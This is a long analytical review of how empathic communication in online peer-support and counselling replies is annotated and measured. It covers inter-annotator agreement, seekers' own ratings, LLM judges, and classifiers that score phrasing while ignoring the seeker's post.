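Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found roughly that in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three authors with expertise in communication, two of them senior professors, relabelled 50 of the Reddit pairs. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between "absent" and "strong" four times as heavily as one between neighbouring labels. Across pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 for explorations, but only from 0.35 to 0.56 for emotional reactions and from 0.26 to 0.62 for interpretations.

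Explorations are mostly questions, and people can agree on whether a reply contains a question, but understanding is harder to see. With a separate scheme that Kumar and colleagues designed, the experts also agreed more about encouraging the other person to say more (median kappa 0.69) than about demonstrating understanding (0.43), so EPITOME's wording can't be the only cause. The experts had only a brief introduction to each scheme and no practice rounds, so proper training would probably raise their agreement. Their kappas also aren't directly comparable with the crowdworkers' 0.6865, which comes from different pairs and is apparently unweighted.

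The crowdworkers found strong interpretations in half of the 50 replies, while the experts found them in a fifth. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context. One of their examples suggests another explanation. A supporter remarked that it is hard to be alone and mentioned getting back in touch with an old friend. The experts labeled the interpretation weak, based on the remark about being alone. The crowdworker labeled it strong and cited the old friend, which the researchers discount because it isn't directly about feelings.

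But under Sharma and colleagues' rules, a supporter who describes a similar experience has given a strong interpretation, so the crowdworker may have been following the training. If so, the disagreement is about whether self-disclosure counts as empathy, and more careful annotators wouldn't resolve it.

Language models can now do this kind of labelling too. On interpretations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had a weighted kappa of 0.59 with the experts' median label, compared with 0.37 for crowdworkers. The model was helped by a prompt containing the researchers' guidance on empathic communication and three expert-scored examples. The result shows that a model can apply a particular group's standard fairly consistently, which is useful once people have decided whose standard to use.

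### Discussing the hard cases

For *AcnEmpathize*, Lee and Parde (2024) used EPITOME's questions in a simpler way to label 12,212 posts from a forum about the emotional effects of acne. A post counted as empathetic if it expressed empathy in any of EPITOME's three ways. Three annotators, one of them an author, found empathy in 2,976 posts.

The annotators spent much of their discussion on short, common phrases. They decided that "I've been there too" counts as empathy, because relating to someone's experience usually involves understanding how it feels. "Good luck" doesn't count, because it expresses only kindness. They excluded an angry reply, "What the hell is wrong with him?", because they couldn't tell whether the writer was empathising without looking at the earlier post. They also excluded "I am so glad to hear the cysts are gone!" because it is about the writer's own feelings.

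That last decision is odd because "I feel really sad for you", the model example of a strong emotional reaction, is also about the writer's own feelings. Supporters get credit for sharing a seeker's sadness but not for sharing their relief. Another team could reasonably decide the other way, and its classifier would learn a different idea of empathy from the same forum.

The three annotators reached an alpha of 0.763 on 900 posts before they discussed them, and "perfect" agreement afterwards, which only means that they talked until they agreed. The earlier figure is the better guide to the reliability of the labels on the other 11,000-plus posts, because a single person labelled each of those.

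### A code for every sentence

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that therapists often use to help people change their behaviour. Supervisors use a coding system called Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) to assess how well a counsellor practises it. Welivita and Pu adapted this system to written replies. In their version, each sentence gets exactly one of 15 labels.

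Some labels cover open and closed questions, giving information, and *reflections*, in which the listener restates what the speaker said. A reflection is *simple* if it only rephrases and *complex* if it adds meaning. Other labels cover behaviour that motivational interviewing encourages, such as affirming the speaker, expressing sympathy, or asking permission before giving advice. Others cover behaviour it discourages: advising without permission, confronting, giving orders and warning. Welivita and Pu added a label for self-disclosure, which MITI lacks, because peer supporters do it so often. No label is called "empathy". Reflections are probably the closest, since a listener has to understand a problem to restate it well.

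The researchers took 1,000 dialogues from RED, a Reddit dataset they helped create, and 1,000 exchanges from CounselChat, a website where professional counsellors answer questions from the public. The replies contained 17,261 sentences. In the Reddit dialogues, the most common labels were self-disclosure (1,216 sentences) and giving information (1,213), and the rarest was warning (46). The project's purpose was to compare peers with counsellors, and that comparison depends on how far these labels can be trusted.

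Twelve people with counselling training labelled the replies after completing a tutorial and a practice task. Two of them labelled each sentence. They earned $10 per batch, plus a $5 bonus if their agreement with their partner was above average. This bonus encourages care, but it also rewards people for guessing what their partner will choose.

The two counsellors chose the same label for only 41.43% of sentences. With so many labels, they would have agreed on about 11% by chance, so this is better than it sounds (kappa was 0.339). They most often confused complex reflections with giving information, a label that also covers opinions. "Work is just the one place that isn't quiet" could be either, depending on whether the supporter is restating what the woman meant or telling her something about herself. In the Reddit replies, they also tended to confuse affirming with sympathy, and unrequested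 advice with orders.

Much like the experts who used EPITOME, the counsellors could recognise a personal story fairly easily but found it harder to tell whether a sentence showed understanding.

### Did the judges create the agreement?

Welivita and Pu then asked the four counsellors who had agreed most often with their partners to judge the 10,109 disputed sentences. For each sentence, a judge saw both labels and was told to pick one unless neither fitted. The judges picked one of the two for 8,875 sentences, and kappa rose to 0.529. For 841 of the sentences still unresolved, the researchers removed a label from a counsellor with a poor record of agreement and asked a second judge to choose between the remaining labels. This settled another 784 sentences and brought kappa to 0.545.

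Most of that rise follows from the procedure. A disputed sentence starts with two labels that don't match. If the judge adds a third label that matches one of them, one of the three possible pairs now agrees, so agreement on that sentence rises from zero to a third regardless of which label the judge chose or why.

If the judges had tossed a coin between the two labels every time, average agreement between pairs of labels would have risen from 41% to 61%, and kappa to about 0.56, slightly higher than with the real judges, who sometimes rejected both labels. The same calculation with the real judges' choices gives a kappa of 0.53, very close to the published figure after the first round of judging, so this does seem to be how that figure was produced.

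There is some evidence that the judges did better than chance. The researchers hid test sentences among the disputed ones. Each test sentence had one label that both counsellors had agreed on and another chosen at random. The judges picked the agreed label 84.3% of the time. This shows that they were paying attention, but they still chose the random label about one time in six, even though a random label is often obviously wrong.

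The second round of judging is more informative. The second judge agreed with the first judge 73% of the time and with the remaining counsellor only about 20% of the time, so judges apparently shared a way of reading these sentences. But they had been chosen because they agreed with other people, and the sentences in this round were a small and unusual group.

The final labels may well be better than the original ones, since a good annotator's second look at a hard sentence can improve its label, but the rise in kappa doesn't show that they are. To test this, the researchers would have needed a third counsellor to label the disputed sentences without seeing the first two answers. A kappa of 0.339 remains the best estimate of agreement between trained counsellors who use this scheme independently. More than half of the final labels come from one counsellor and a judge who was shown that counsellor's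 answer.

### One reply under each scheme

Suppose a fourth stranger answers the woman with the voicemail: "I'm so sorry about your dad. When my mum died I was back at work within days because I couldn't bear the flat. It must be strange to get praised for coping when you're really just avoiding the quiet. Save a copy of that voicemail before you change phones."

EPITOME applies to the whole reply, but it helps to see which sentence earns what:

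| Sentence | EPITOME | Motivational interviewing code |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry about your dad | Strong emotional reaction | Support (sympathy) |
| Back at work within days | Strong interpretation | Self-disclosure |
| Strange to get praised | Strong interpretation | Complex reflection |
| Save the voicemail | Nothing | Advice without permission, or an order |

Sharma and colleagues count absent, weak and strong as 0, 1 and 2 and add up the labels, which gives this reply 4 out of 6. It loses two points because the supporter doesn't ask anything. On the appraisal scale, it might get a 4, since the supporter shares the woman's view of how much effort her days take and why she went back to work. A second annotator could easily give it a 3.

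Deleting the sentence about praise would remove the clearest sign that the supporter understood her. The EPITOME score would stay at 4, because the story about the flat already counts as a strong interpretation. The appraisal rating would probably fall, by an amount that depends on how much the annotator reads into the story. Under the counselling codes, the reply would lose its only reflection.

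The labels would differ more if the supporter had written "When my mum died I was back to normal in a week". An annotator who followed EPITOME strictly could still label this a strong interpretation, because it describes a similar loss. On the appraisal scale it should get a 1, because the two people saw bereavement quite differently. The counselling code would be self-disclosure for either story.

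Researchers classify self-disclosure differently. Welivita and Pu list it under "Other" and treat its value in therapy as an open question. When Lahnala and colleagues divided the same labels into behaviour that follows motivational interviewing and behaviour that goes against it, they put self-disclosure in the second group, with confronting and warning. A sentence about the death of the replier's own mother can therefore be labelled as strong empathy, as "Other", or as contrary to motivational interviewing.

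The advice about the voicemail scores poorly under every scheme. EPITOME doesn't count it, and the counselling scheme marks it as something to avoid because she didn't ask for it. An appraisal annotator might give it a little credit, since it implies that losing the recording would hurt her. The advice could still be very useful to her, but only she could say whether it was.

### Whether the labels are interchangeable

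If these schemes captured the same thing, training a model on one should help it with another. Lahnala and colleagues tested this with 18 labelling tasks, including all three schemes. They trained a small language model on one task and then a second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. The extra training rarely improved results and often made them worse. A model trained only on the appraisal ratings made predictions that correlated with the true ratings at 0.43. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40 when the model was first trained on one of the EPITOME questions, and 0.40 when it was first trained on the counselling codes.

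These differences are small, and the appraisal dataset has only about a thousand replies, so the result is not enough to conclude that EPITOME training does harm. A larger model might also transfer more. But the result doesn't support the common practice of treating all "empathy" scores as measures of the same quality.

The schemes also seem to differ in how much the seeker's post matters. Zhou and Jurgens found that a model trained on the supporter's words alone explained about 9% of the variation in appraisal ratings, while one trained on both sides of the exchange explained about 30%. The test set had only around a hundred replies, but the gap is what one would expect if annotators were rating how well a reply fit the seeker's situation.

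When Sharma and colleagues removed the seeker's post from their model's input, its accuracy on the Reddit pairs fell by less than one percentage point on each of the three questions. On a measure that gives rare labels more weight, its score for explorations fell by eight points, but its score for interpretations, which reflect whether a reply shows understanding of the seeker, hardly changed.

This doesn't prove that the annotators ignored the posts. The model may have been too weak to use them, and Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Lee and colleagues that empathy models tend not to use that context. But a classifier like this can give a high score to "This must be terrifying" under a post by someone who isn't frightened.

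## Whether the labels measure what a seeker feels

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. Two people who count the question marks in every reply will agree almost perfectly, but their count would be a poor guide to how understood the woman with the voicemail felt. Agreement shows that labels are *reliable*, but not that they are *valid*, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure.

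Poor reliability limits how valid the labels can be. The ratings of Zhou and Jurgens's two annotators correlated at 0.58. If their errors were random, one annotator's ratings could correlate with anything else, including the seeker's feelings, at no more than about 0.76, the square root of 0.58. The actual correlation with the seeker's feelings could be anywhere below that, and measuring it requires evidence of those feelings other than more labels.

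### Seekers' own ratings

Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison between recipients' own ratings and outside readers' judgments. They used a dataset that Yin, Jia and Wakslak published in 2024, in which 501 paid participants recorded themselves describing a complicated personal situation. Some received a written reply from another participant, and the rest received one from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They then rated how the reply made them feel. Later, crowdworkers read the exchanges and judged how each reply would make its recipient feel.

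Kumar and colleagues asked their three communication experts the same questions about 50 of the exchanges with human replies. For six of the questions, they also had the recipients' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how far the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for.

The crowdworkers' ratings agreed with the seekers' at a median weighted kappa of 0.33. The experts' median was only 0.11, although they were trying to predict the seeker's feelings rather than apply a professional standard. Pairs of experts agreed more closely with each other on the same questions, with kappas of 0.39 to 0.69, so they shared a view of these replies that doesn't match the seekers' ratings.

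Some of the gap may come from how people use a rating scale. Seekers mostly chose 5, 6 or 7. Crowdworkers were generous too, and gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions in the whole study. This matters because weighted kappa penalises a difference in average ratings as well as a difference in ranking. With the squared weights that Kumar and colleagues used, the formula for two raters A and B works out as:

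kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + (mean of A − mean of B)²)

Suppose two groups of annotators each give ratings that correlate with the seekers' at 0.5, and all three sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 1. If the first group's average is one point below the seekers', its kappa is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33. If the second group's average is two points below, its kappa is 1 / (1 + 1 + 4) = 0.17. The second group's kappa is lower because it rates more strictly, not because it is worse at telling a comforting reply from a hollow one.

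Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that seekers and crowdworkers may both rate replies highly out of politeness, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. The sample is also small, and most seekers' ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little variation to predict. The results suggest that neither crowdworkers' nor experts' labels are a good substitute for asking the seeker, but they don't establish that crowdworkers understand seekers better than experts do.

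Language models agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers. On the six questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had kappas of 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts' median rating but only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowdworkers'. Across all 21 questions, its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the median between experts (0.58). According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), models can judge empathy almost as well as human experts, but this only means that they agree with experts. Kumar and colleagues didn't report how well the model agreed with seekers. If its ratings are this close to the experts', they probably differ from the seekers' in much the same way.

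The model was weak at judging whether a supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its kappa with the experts was 0.17, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.35 to 0.51. Dismissive replies are among the most important for an automatic judge to detect.

Some papers report "perceived empathy" without asking the person who received the message. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, had raters judge messages from about 1,800 customer-service chats. Perceived sympathy averaged 3.48 out of 5 when the message expressed sympathy and 3.04 when it didn't. Perceived helpfulness was almost the same in both cases, and it correlated much more strongly with satisfaction with the chat (0.58) than perceived sympathy did (0.10). So expressing sympathy and satisfying someone seem to be different things, at least in customer service. But the raters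 were outsiders who imagined being the customer. Xu and Jiang acknowledge this limitation, and add that customers' own feedback can be biased too.

### Reading emotions from a post

To judge whether a supporter understood a seeker, an annotator first has to work out what the seeker feels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested how well outsiders do this with ordinary social media posts. They collected 729 posts from 123 people in the United States, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or "neutral" if none. Six other people and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these.

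The outsiders did poorly at matching the authors' labels. Depending on the emotion, the kappa between those labels and the majority label from outsiders, human or machine, ranged from 0 to 0.45. The average F1 was 0.32 for annotators who resembled the author, 0.28 for those who didn't and 0.40 for the models. With so many emotions to choose from, some of the errors must be near misses, such as "joy" for "excitement".

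Annotators who resembled the author did a little better than those who didn't. For grief and sadness, they did about as well as the models or better. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference.

Many of the worst mismatches involved posts without emotional words. One poster wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Other mismatches involved Reddit comments that were hard to interpret without the rest of the conversation. The woman with the voicemail presents a similar difficulty because she writes about a quiet house and never says she is lonely.

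The result may not carry over fully to support forums. Most of the posts included images, few were likely to be about serious distress, and people who ask strangers for support often name their feelings outright. A few authors also seem to have labelled their own posts carelessly.

*Reading between the lines* (2026), however, reports that language models match or exceed people at inferring emotions from words alone, and suggests that people may not use all the information words contain. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, in which the models beat most human annotators but still often disagreed with the authors.

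### The case for expert labels

A reply can comfort a seeker without being sound support. A man who has stopped taking his medication may feel best understood by the stranger who tells him he was right to stop. He might give that reply a high rating, even though a doctor would want it removed. If a dataset contains only seekers' ratings, his rating will count as evidence of good support.

Experts also seem better at noticing when a supporter brushes someone off. Kumar and colleagues had experts and crowdworkers rate practice conversations about problems at work. In one, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding.

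In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought that the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is slightly unfair, because as many as eleven crowdworkers rated some conversations, which made it more likely that at least one would disagree. Still, Kumar and colleagues may be right that untrained people give supporters credit for meaning well.

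In Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, however, untrained participants reliably picked out the responses that met expert criteria as the ones that expressed more empathy. This supports the criteria as a guide to expressed empathy, but it doesn't show how it feels to receive such a response.

Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, take the opposite side and chose annotators without medical training to decide which patients' messages to doctors call for empathy. They argue that the patient will be the one reading the answer, and cite research in which patients and clinicians often disagreed about how empathetic the clinician had been. But their annotators, a computer science graduate and a linguistics graduate, weren't the patients who wrote the messages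 either.

The choice of annotator depends on what the labels are for. Only seekers can report whether they felt understood, while experts are better placed to judge whether a reply was safe, so a single "empathy" score can't represent both.

### Different scores for the same condolences

Even two models of "empathy" can score the same reply very differently. Zhou and Jurgens scored the condolences they studied with their own model and with one that Buechel and colleagues built in 2018. Buechel and colleagues trained theirs on written reactions to news stories from people who also rated their own feelings on a psychological questionnaire. The 2018 model's score is closer to a measure of compassion, while Zhou and Jurgens's is meant to show whether the supporter sees the situation as the seeker does.

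The two scores correlated at 0.343, so they share about 12% of their variation (0.343² ≈ 0.12). Some of the mismatch must be noise, because Zhou and Jurgens's model is only moderately accurate and the other was designed for reactions to news. Noise lowers the correlation between any two measures, so compassion and shared appraisal may be more closely related than their scores are. Still, researchers who swapped one model for the other would rank condolences quite differently. The two scores also had opposite relationships with whether the seeker thanked the supporter.

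The transfer experiment by Lahnala and colleagues, in which training on one empathy task rarely helped a model with another, also gives some evidence about which definitions carry over best. Its 18 tasks came from nine datasets and included applying the Reddit labelling schemes, predicting news readers' ratings of their own empathy, and identifying the emotion behind a conversation. The researchers kept the language model fixed, trained add-on layers for each task, and used each task as preparation for each of the other 17, which gave 306 pairings.

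The researchers' ratings of each task's definition, and of how directly its labels reflected that definition, best predicted how much the preparation changed performance. The amount of data was a weaker predictor, and the similarity of the texts in the two datasets didn't help predict the change at all.

The researchers sorted the tasks into groups to see which ones helped. "Direct" tasks label specific components of empathy, as the counselling codes do. "Abstract" tasks, which include the appraisal ratings and EPITOME's three questions, reduce the definition to something broader. "Adjacent" tasks cover related topics such as emotion. Direct tasks produced significant gains most often and did the least harm. No preparation significantly improved an abstract task.

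A likely reason is that a precise label picks out similar language in different settings. An open question looks much the same on Reddit as in a counselling session, so a model can reuse what it learned from one in the other. An overall empathy score combines warmth, understanding and perhaps self-disclosure in proportions that vary from team to team, so a model trained on one team's scores may have to be retrained to predict another's.

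The evidence for this is fairly thin. Harm was more common than benefit in every group, and the researchers based the groups on a few hours of discussion among themselves. They claim to have shown only that the definition of empathy affects the results, not that precise labels make better training data.

Dividing empathy into more questions helps only if annotators can tell the questions apart. In the dataset with seekers' ratings, Kumar and colleagues found that the experts' answers to eight of the nine questions overlapped so much that over 90% of the variation in each could be predicted from their answers to the other questions. Their ratings for "understood", "validated" and "seen" measured nearly the same thing. The experts' low agreement with seekers on six questions is therefore weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

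Many studies don't divide empathy into components. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 systems and found that researchers tended to rely on a single empathy score that others couldn't reproduce.

### Whether classifiers use the seeker's post

Expressed empathy is a response to somebody, so a classifier should need the post to rate the reply. Zhou and Jurgens's best model explained about three times as much of the variation in ratings with both texts (an R² of 0.297) as with the supporter's text alone (0.094). A simpler model showed the same pattern, at 0.128 and 0.044. The size of the gap is uncertain. It was smaller when the researchers first gave the better model extra training on Reddit comments (0.156 and 0.082), and the test set was so small that results can shift this much by chance.

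The classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained on EPITOME labels lost much less on Reddit when they removed the post. These are its F1 scores, averaged so that "none", "weak" and "strong" count equally:

| | Reddit, with post | Reddit, without | TalkLife, with post | TalkLife, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 74.46 | 71.47 | 74.29 | 73.52 |
| Interpretations | 62.60 | 62.41 | 67.46 | 63.23 |
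| Explorations | 72.58 | 64.59 | 73.47 | 70.80 |

The small loss for emotional reactions is reasonable because that label covers the supporter's own warmth, and "I feel really sad for you" is warm in reply to almost any post.

The drop in score for explorations on Reddit looks more substantial, but unrelated changes to the training lowered the score just as much. It was 64.44 without the words that annotators had highlighted as evidence and 65.26 without the preliminary training on forum text. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the classifier was using the post.

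Interpretations should depend most on the post. Their score hardly changed on Reddit but fell about four points on TalkLife, where the classifier had more than twice as many labelled training pairs. Perhaps a classifier can learn to use the post given enough examples.

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, went further and built a classifier that isn't given the post. It compares each sentence of a reply with phrases that EPITOME's annotators had highlighted as empathetic, and bases its label on the closest matches. It was right on 88% to 95% of the Reddit replies, depending on the type of empathy, compared with 79% to 93% for Sharma and colleagues' classifier. Its F1 score was about the same as that classifier's for interpretations but 15 points lower for emotional reactions and 11 lower for explorations, so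 it was apparently worse at the rarer labels.

It also did well at finding the empathetic words within a reply, sometimes with only three example phrases per question. For emotional reactions, these were "I know how you feel", "I'm sorry" and "I feel you". But the researchers chose the phrases by looking at the test results, and on one of their two measures a program that never highlighted anything would have scored almost as well.

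In their other, more telling experiment, they took 1,000 conversations of small talk and 1,000 about technical problems with Ubuntu, a computer operating system, and inserted a stock phrase into a reply in each. Sharma and colleagues' classifier then detected an emotional reaction in 997 of the small-talk replies and 992 of the technical ones. When the inserted phrases were questions such as "What happened?", it detected an exploration in 969 of the small-talk replies and 994 of the technical ones.

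The results for interpretations were more mixed. The classifier found them in 695 and 444 replies when the phrase varied, but in 990 and 989 when it was always "I feel the same way". The other two phrases, "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel", must have been labeled as interpretations much less often, especially in the technical conversations. Something else in those exchanges must have affected the label, but it could have been the rest of the reply rather than the message it answered.

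Some of these labels are defensible. "I'm sorry" may express weak concern even when the problem is a broken printer, and the researchers were using a mental health classifier on text far outside mental health. The label on "I feel the same way" is harder to defend when nobody has mentioned a feeling. Lee and colleagues suggest a sharper test, in which someone writes "I got promoted!" and receives the reply "That's terrible, I'm sorry."

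A classifier can give a high score to a reply that sounds understanding but misreads the post, because such replies are rare in its training data. Supporters on a forum have usually read the post, so a reply that sounds understanding generally fits. Suppose 100 training replies contain "that must be" followed by a feeling, and annotators labelled 95 of them as strong interpretations. A classifier that learns the phrase gets those 95 right without using the post. Using the post could correct at most five more, and the classifier would have to work out how the seeker feels, which is much harder than recognising a phrase. Training favours whatever reduces errors most easily, so the classifier learns to score phrasing.

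After hundreds of replies, the annotators might also have judged replies by their phrasing. If they did, even those five corrections would disappear, and the classifier would match the labels perfectly without having learned anything about whether a reply fits.

Suppose another stranger tells the woman with the voicemail, "It must be such a relief to be back at work." This reply has the same form as "That must be a lonely thing to get compliments for" and also names a specific feeling, but it repeats the mistake everyone around her is making. A classifier that scores phrasing would probably rate both replies as strong interpretations, so training a chatbot to raise its score would not favor the reply about loneliness.

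### Ways to get better labels

One easy improvement is to keep each annotator's rating instead of merging them. An average of 3 on the appraisal scale could come from two 3s or from a 1 and a 5, and these are very different replies. Randhawa and colleagues recommend models that learn from several annotators' views. Their own two annotators disagreed on 24% of messages about emotional reactions and 31% about interpretations. Merging can also hide the hard cases. When they compared GPT-4o with people, they calculated agreement (kappas of 0.61 and 0.66) only on messages where the two people had agreed.

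Separate ratings aren't available in a dataset like EPITOME, which has only one label for each pair of post and reply. Even where they are available, they come from outsiders, whose opinions may all differ from the seeker's.

Asking seekers directly would fix that, and Li and colleagues recommend collecting feedback and explanations from the people who wrote the posts. Yin, Jia and Wakslak showed that this is feasible with paid volunteers. It is much harder with someone who has just posted on r/SuicideWatch, because a questionnaire could burden or harm them. Seekers also tend to rate everything highly, but this is a smaller problem because researchers could ask them which of two replies was better. An answer given straight after reading still can't show whether the reply helped a week later.

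Another approach is to label things that annotators can see. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed much better on whether a supporter gave advice or shifted the focus to themselves (median kappas of about 0.7 or higher) than on whether the supporter showed understanding. Their agreement on questions was about as high. But these labels capture less, since "asked a question" applies whether the question comes across as interest or as an interrogation.

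In *EMPA*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) combine specific checks of this kind with scores for whole conversations. They argue that scoring one reply at a time rewards models for matching the user's emotion and mistakes intense sympathy for effective support. This seems right for chatbots, which can follow up on a bad reply or keep repeating it. But the users in their test are language models playing characters, so the test measures the effect on a simulated seeker rather than a real one.

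Researchers can also check directly whether a classifier uses the post when it scores a reply. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process speech, places the same recorded utterance in different contexts that change its meaning. A team with a Reddit dataset could similarly move replies to other posts and see whether their scores fall. This needs no new annotators, but random swaps mostly produce obvious mismatches, such as condolences under a post about exams. A classifier could pass by matching topics and still give a high score to a reply that misreads the post, such as "It must be such a relief to be back at work." To test for that error, someone who understands the post has to write a wrong reply on purpose.

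## How peers and counsellors express support

Researchers can use labels to study what supporters tend to write, even when those labels can't measure how understood a seeker felt. Some kinds of content, such as advice and personal stories, are fairly easy to recognise, and researchers have counted them in several large collections of replies.

### How condolences change with length

Most condolences in Zhou and Jurgens's corpus are short, but a minority are very long, which raises the mean to 48 words, more than twice the median. To compare long condolences with short ones, the researchers used a topic model called LDA, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts and treats each text as a mixture of these groups, or topics.

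The researchers had the software produce 20 topics, then named each one themselves after looking at its most typical words. "Sympathy" includes "loss", "prayers" and "condolences", and "personal experience" includes "dad", "died" and "ago". Two topics called "advice" consist largely of general words such as "you", "can", "feel" and "don't".

The researchers then grouped condolences of three to ten sentences by length and estimated how much of each topic appeared in the first sentence, the second and so on. Sympathy was the main theme in those of three or four sentences. Mid-length condolences still tended to open with sympathy, but their writers then described a similar experience of their own. The longest condolences contained a lot of advice, and sympathy was no longer among the five leading topics in those of eight or ten sentences.

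The two advice topics together would make up no more than about a third of the longest condolences, because the leading topic's weight never gets much above 0.16 in any position. If all 20 topics were equally common, each would have a weight of 0.05. The method probably understates the differences between topic weights somewhat, because a single sentence has few words from which to estimate a mixture.

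The label "advice" may also be too broad. The reply beginning "So people keep praising you for coping, when really..." gives the woman with the voicemail no advice, but it uses "people", "you" and "when", which are all typical of the second advice topic. Zhou and Jurgens say the longest condolences contain both advice and reframing. They see the move from sympathy to personal experience to advice as an increasing focus on the seeker. That seems right for replies like the one about work, but less so for a supporter who tells the woman to take up yoga, since that advice could ignore everything she wrote even though it is addressed to her.

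Long condolences are rare, but they matter for training because a 200-word reply contains nearly as much text as ten typical ones. Training on the whole corpus would expose a model to more advice than someone might expect from reading a few replies at random.

### How much empathy TalkLife replies express

Sharma and colleagues ran their EPITOME classifier on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, the peer support network that supplied most of their labelled data. They used an indicator filled in by seekers to select conversations about mental health, excluding ordinary chat such as Christmas greetings. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6, which they consider low.

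An average near 1 is low compared with the maximum of 6, but a reply scores 6 only if it expresses strong warmth, shows specific understanding and asks a specific question. The reply about work would probably score 2. The average would be about 1 if half the replies had one strong element and the other half had none. Without scores for trained counsellors on the same kind of post, it is hard to say how far TalkLife's supporters fall short.

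The human labels give somewhat higher averages, 1.39 for the TalkLife pairs and 1.56 for the Reddit pairs. Reddit's supporters scored lower than TalkLife's on emotional reactions (0.39 out of 2, against 0.55) but more than twice as high on interpretations (0.89 against 0.41). They may have scored higher on interpretations because they told more stories about similar experiences, which also count as strong interpretations, rather than because they understood seekers better.

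The scores didn't seem to rise with practice. Emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, while interpretations and explorations hardly changed. A falling average could mean that newer members were less warm than older ones, so the researchers followed people who had started giving support in the same year. They left out anyone with fewer than ten posts or less than a year on the site. They found similar trends among moderators and among both more and less active members.

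These checks make it unlikely that newcomers explain the whole decline. They are less conclusive about people leaving, since someone could meet the one-year requirement and still be gone by the third year. If the warmest supporters left first, the average would fall even if nobody's writing changed.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that most supporters don't learn empathy on their own, and cite research in which even therapists often lost skill without feedback. Fatigue could also explain the decline in warmth. Or perhaps regulars stop writing "I'm so sorry" to people they have talked to many times, in which case a lower score needn't mean worse support.

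The researchers also gave feedback to three computer science students, who rewrote low-scoring replies after seeing the classifier's scores and some suggested wording, such as "This must be terrible". The average score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. This shows that people can quickly learn what scores well on EPITOME, though the sample is too small to show much else. One rewrite changed "Try mindful meditation" to a question about whether the seeker had considered meditation, which the researchers counted as an improvement in exploration. The new version is politer and includes some sympathy, but the question is still advice.

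### What happens after the first message

Yeh and colleagues also studied how the two sides changed from turn to turn in RED, their dataset of Reddit conversations. A classifier labelled each message with one of 32 emotions or eight supportive intentions, such as questioning or sympathising. It was only about 64% accurate, so small differences between its categories mean little.

In the supporter's first reply (the second turn), the most common intentions were questioning (35%), agreeing (12%), suggesting (8%) and sympathising (7%). Classifier errors could easily explain why suggesting ranks above sympathising.

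A bigger problem is that the 35% figure for questioning in first replies conflicts with the paper's figure of 10% for all supporter turns. First replies make up at least three quarters of those turns, so 35% would imply an overall figure of at least 26%. The 35% may come from a subset, perhaps the most frequent patterns or the longest conversations. Longer conversations would naturally contain more questions, because a question gives the seeker something to answer.

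Positive emotions were 279% more common in seekers' replies than in their opening posts. But at most 6% of the opening posts were positive, so no more than about 24% of the replies could have been. The most common positive labels were "grateful", "trusting" and "hopeful".

Yeh and colleagues take the change as a sign that the replies lifted seekers' moods, and some of them probably did. But at least a third of the conversations ended after the first reply, and a seeker who found "Stay strong" useless may well have left without answering. The seekers who wrote a third turn were therefore probably more satisfied than average. A seeker can also thank a stranger out of politeness while feeling no better.

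### Peers compared with counsellors

Welivita and Pu compared peers' replies from RED with counsellors' answers on CounselChat by counting how many sentences had each label. They concluded that counsellors asked more questions, reflected more and gave much more information, while peers offered more sympathy and talked more about themselves.

But the counsellors also wrote more. The final labels cover 9,628 of their sentences and 7,183 of the peers'. Dividing by these totals gives a different picture of some of the results:

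| | Peers, sentences | Counsellors, sentences | Peers, share | Counsellors, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 617 | 764 | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Reflections | 814 | 1,036 | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| Information | 1,213 | 3,643 | 16.9% | 37.8% |
| Advice | 938 | 1,831 | 13.1% | 19.0% |
| Sympathy | 815 | 418 | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| Encouragement or praise | 517 | 428 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Self-disclosure | 1,216 | 174 | 16.9% | 1.8% |
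| Orders | 438 | 460 | 6.1% | 4.8% |

The counsellors' lead in questions and reflections disappears, and peers are slightly ahead. Those differences are too small to mean much, and the labels are too unreliable to show which group leads, especially since annotators often confused information with complex reflections. If one in ten "information" sentences on each side were really a reflection, counsellors would lead again, by 14.5% to 13.0%.

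The gaps in information and self-disclosure are far too large to explain in this way. Counsellors devote more than twice as much of their writing to information as peers do. Peers devote about nine times as much of theirs to self-disclosure as counsellors do, and a much larger share of their sentences to sympathy.

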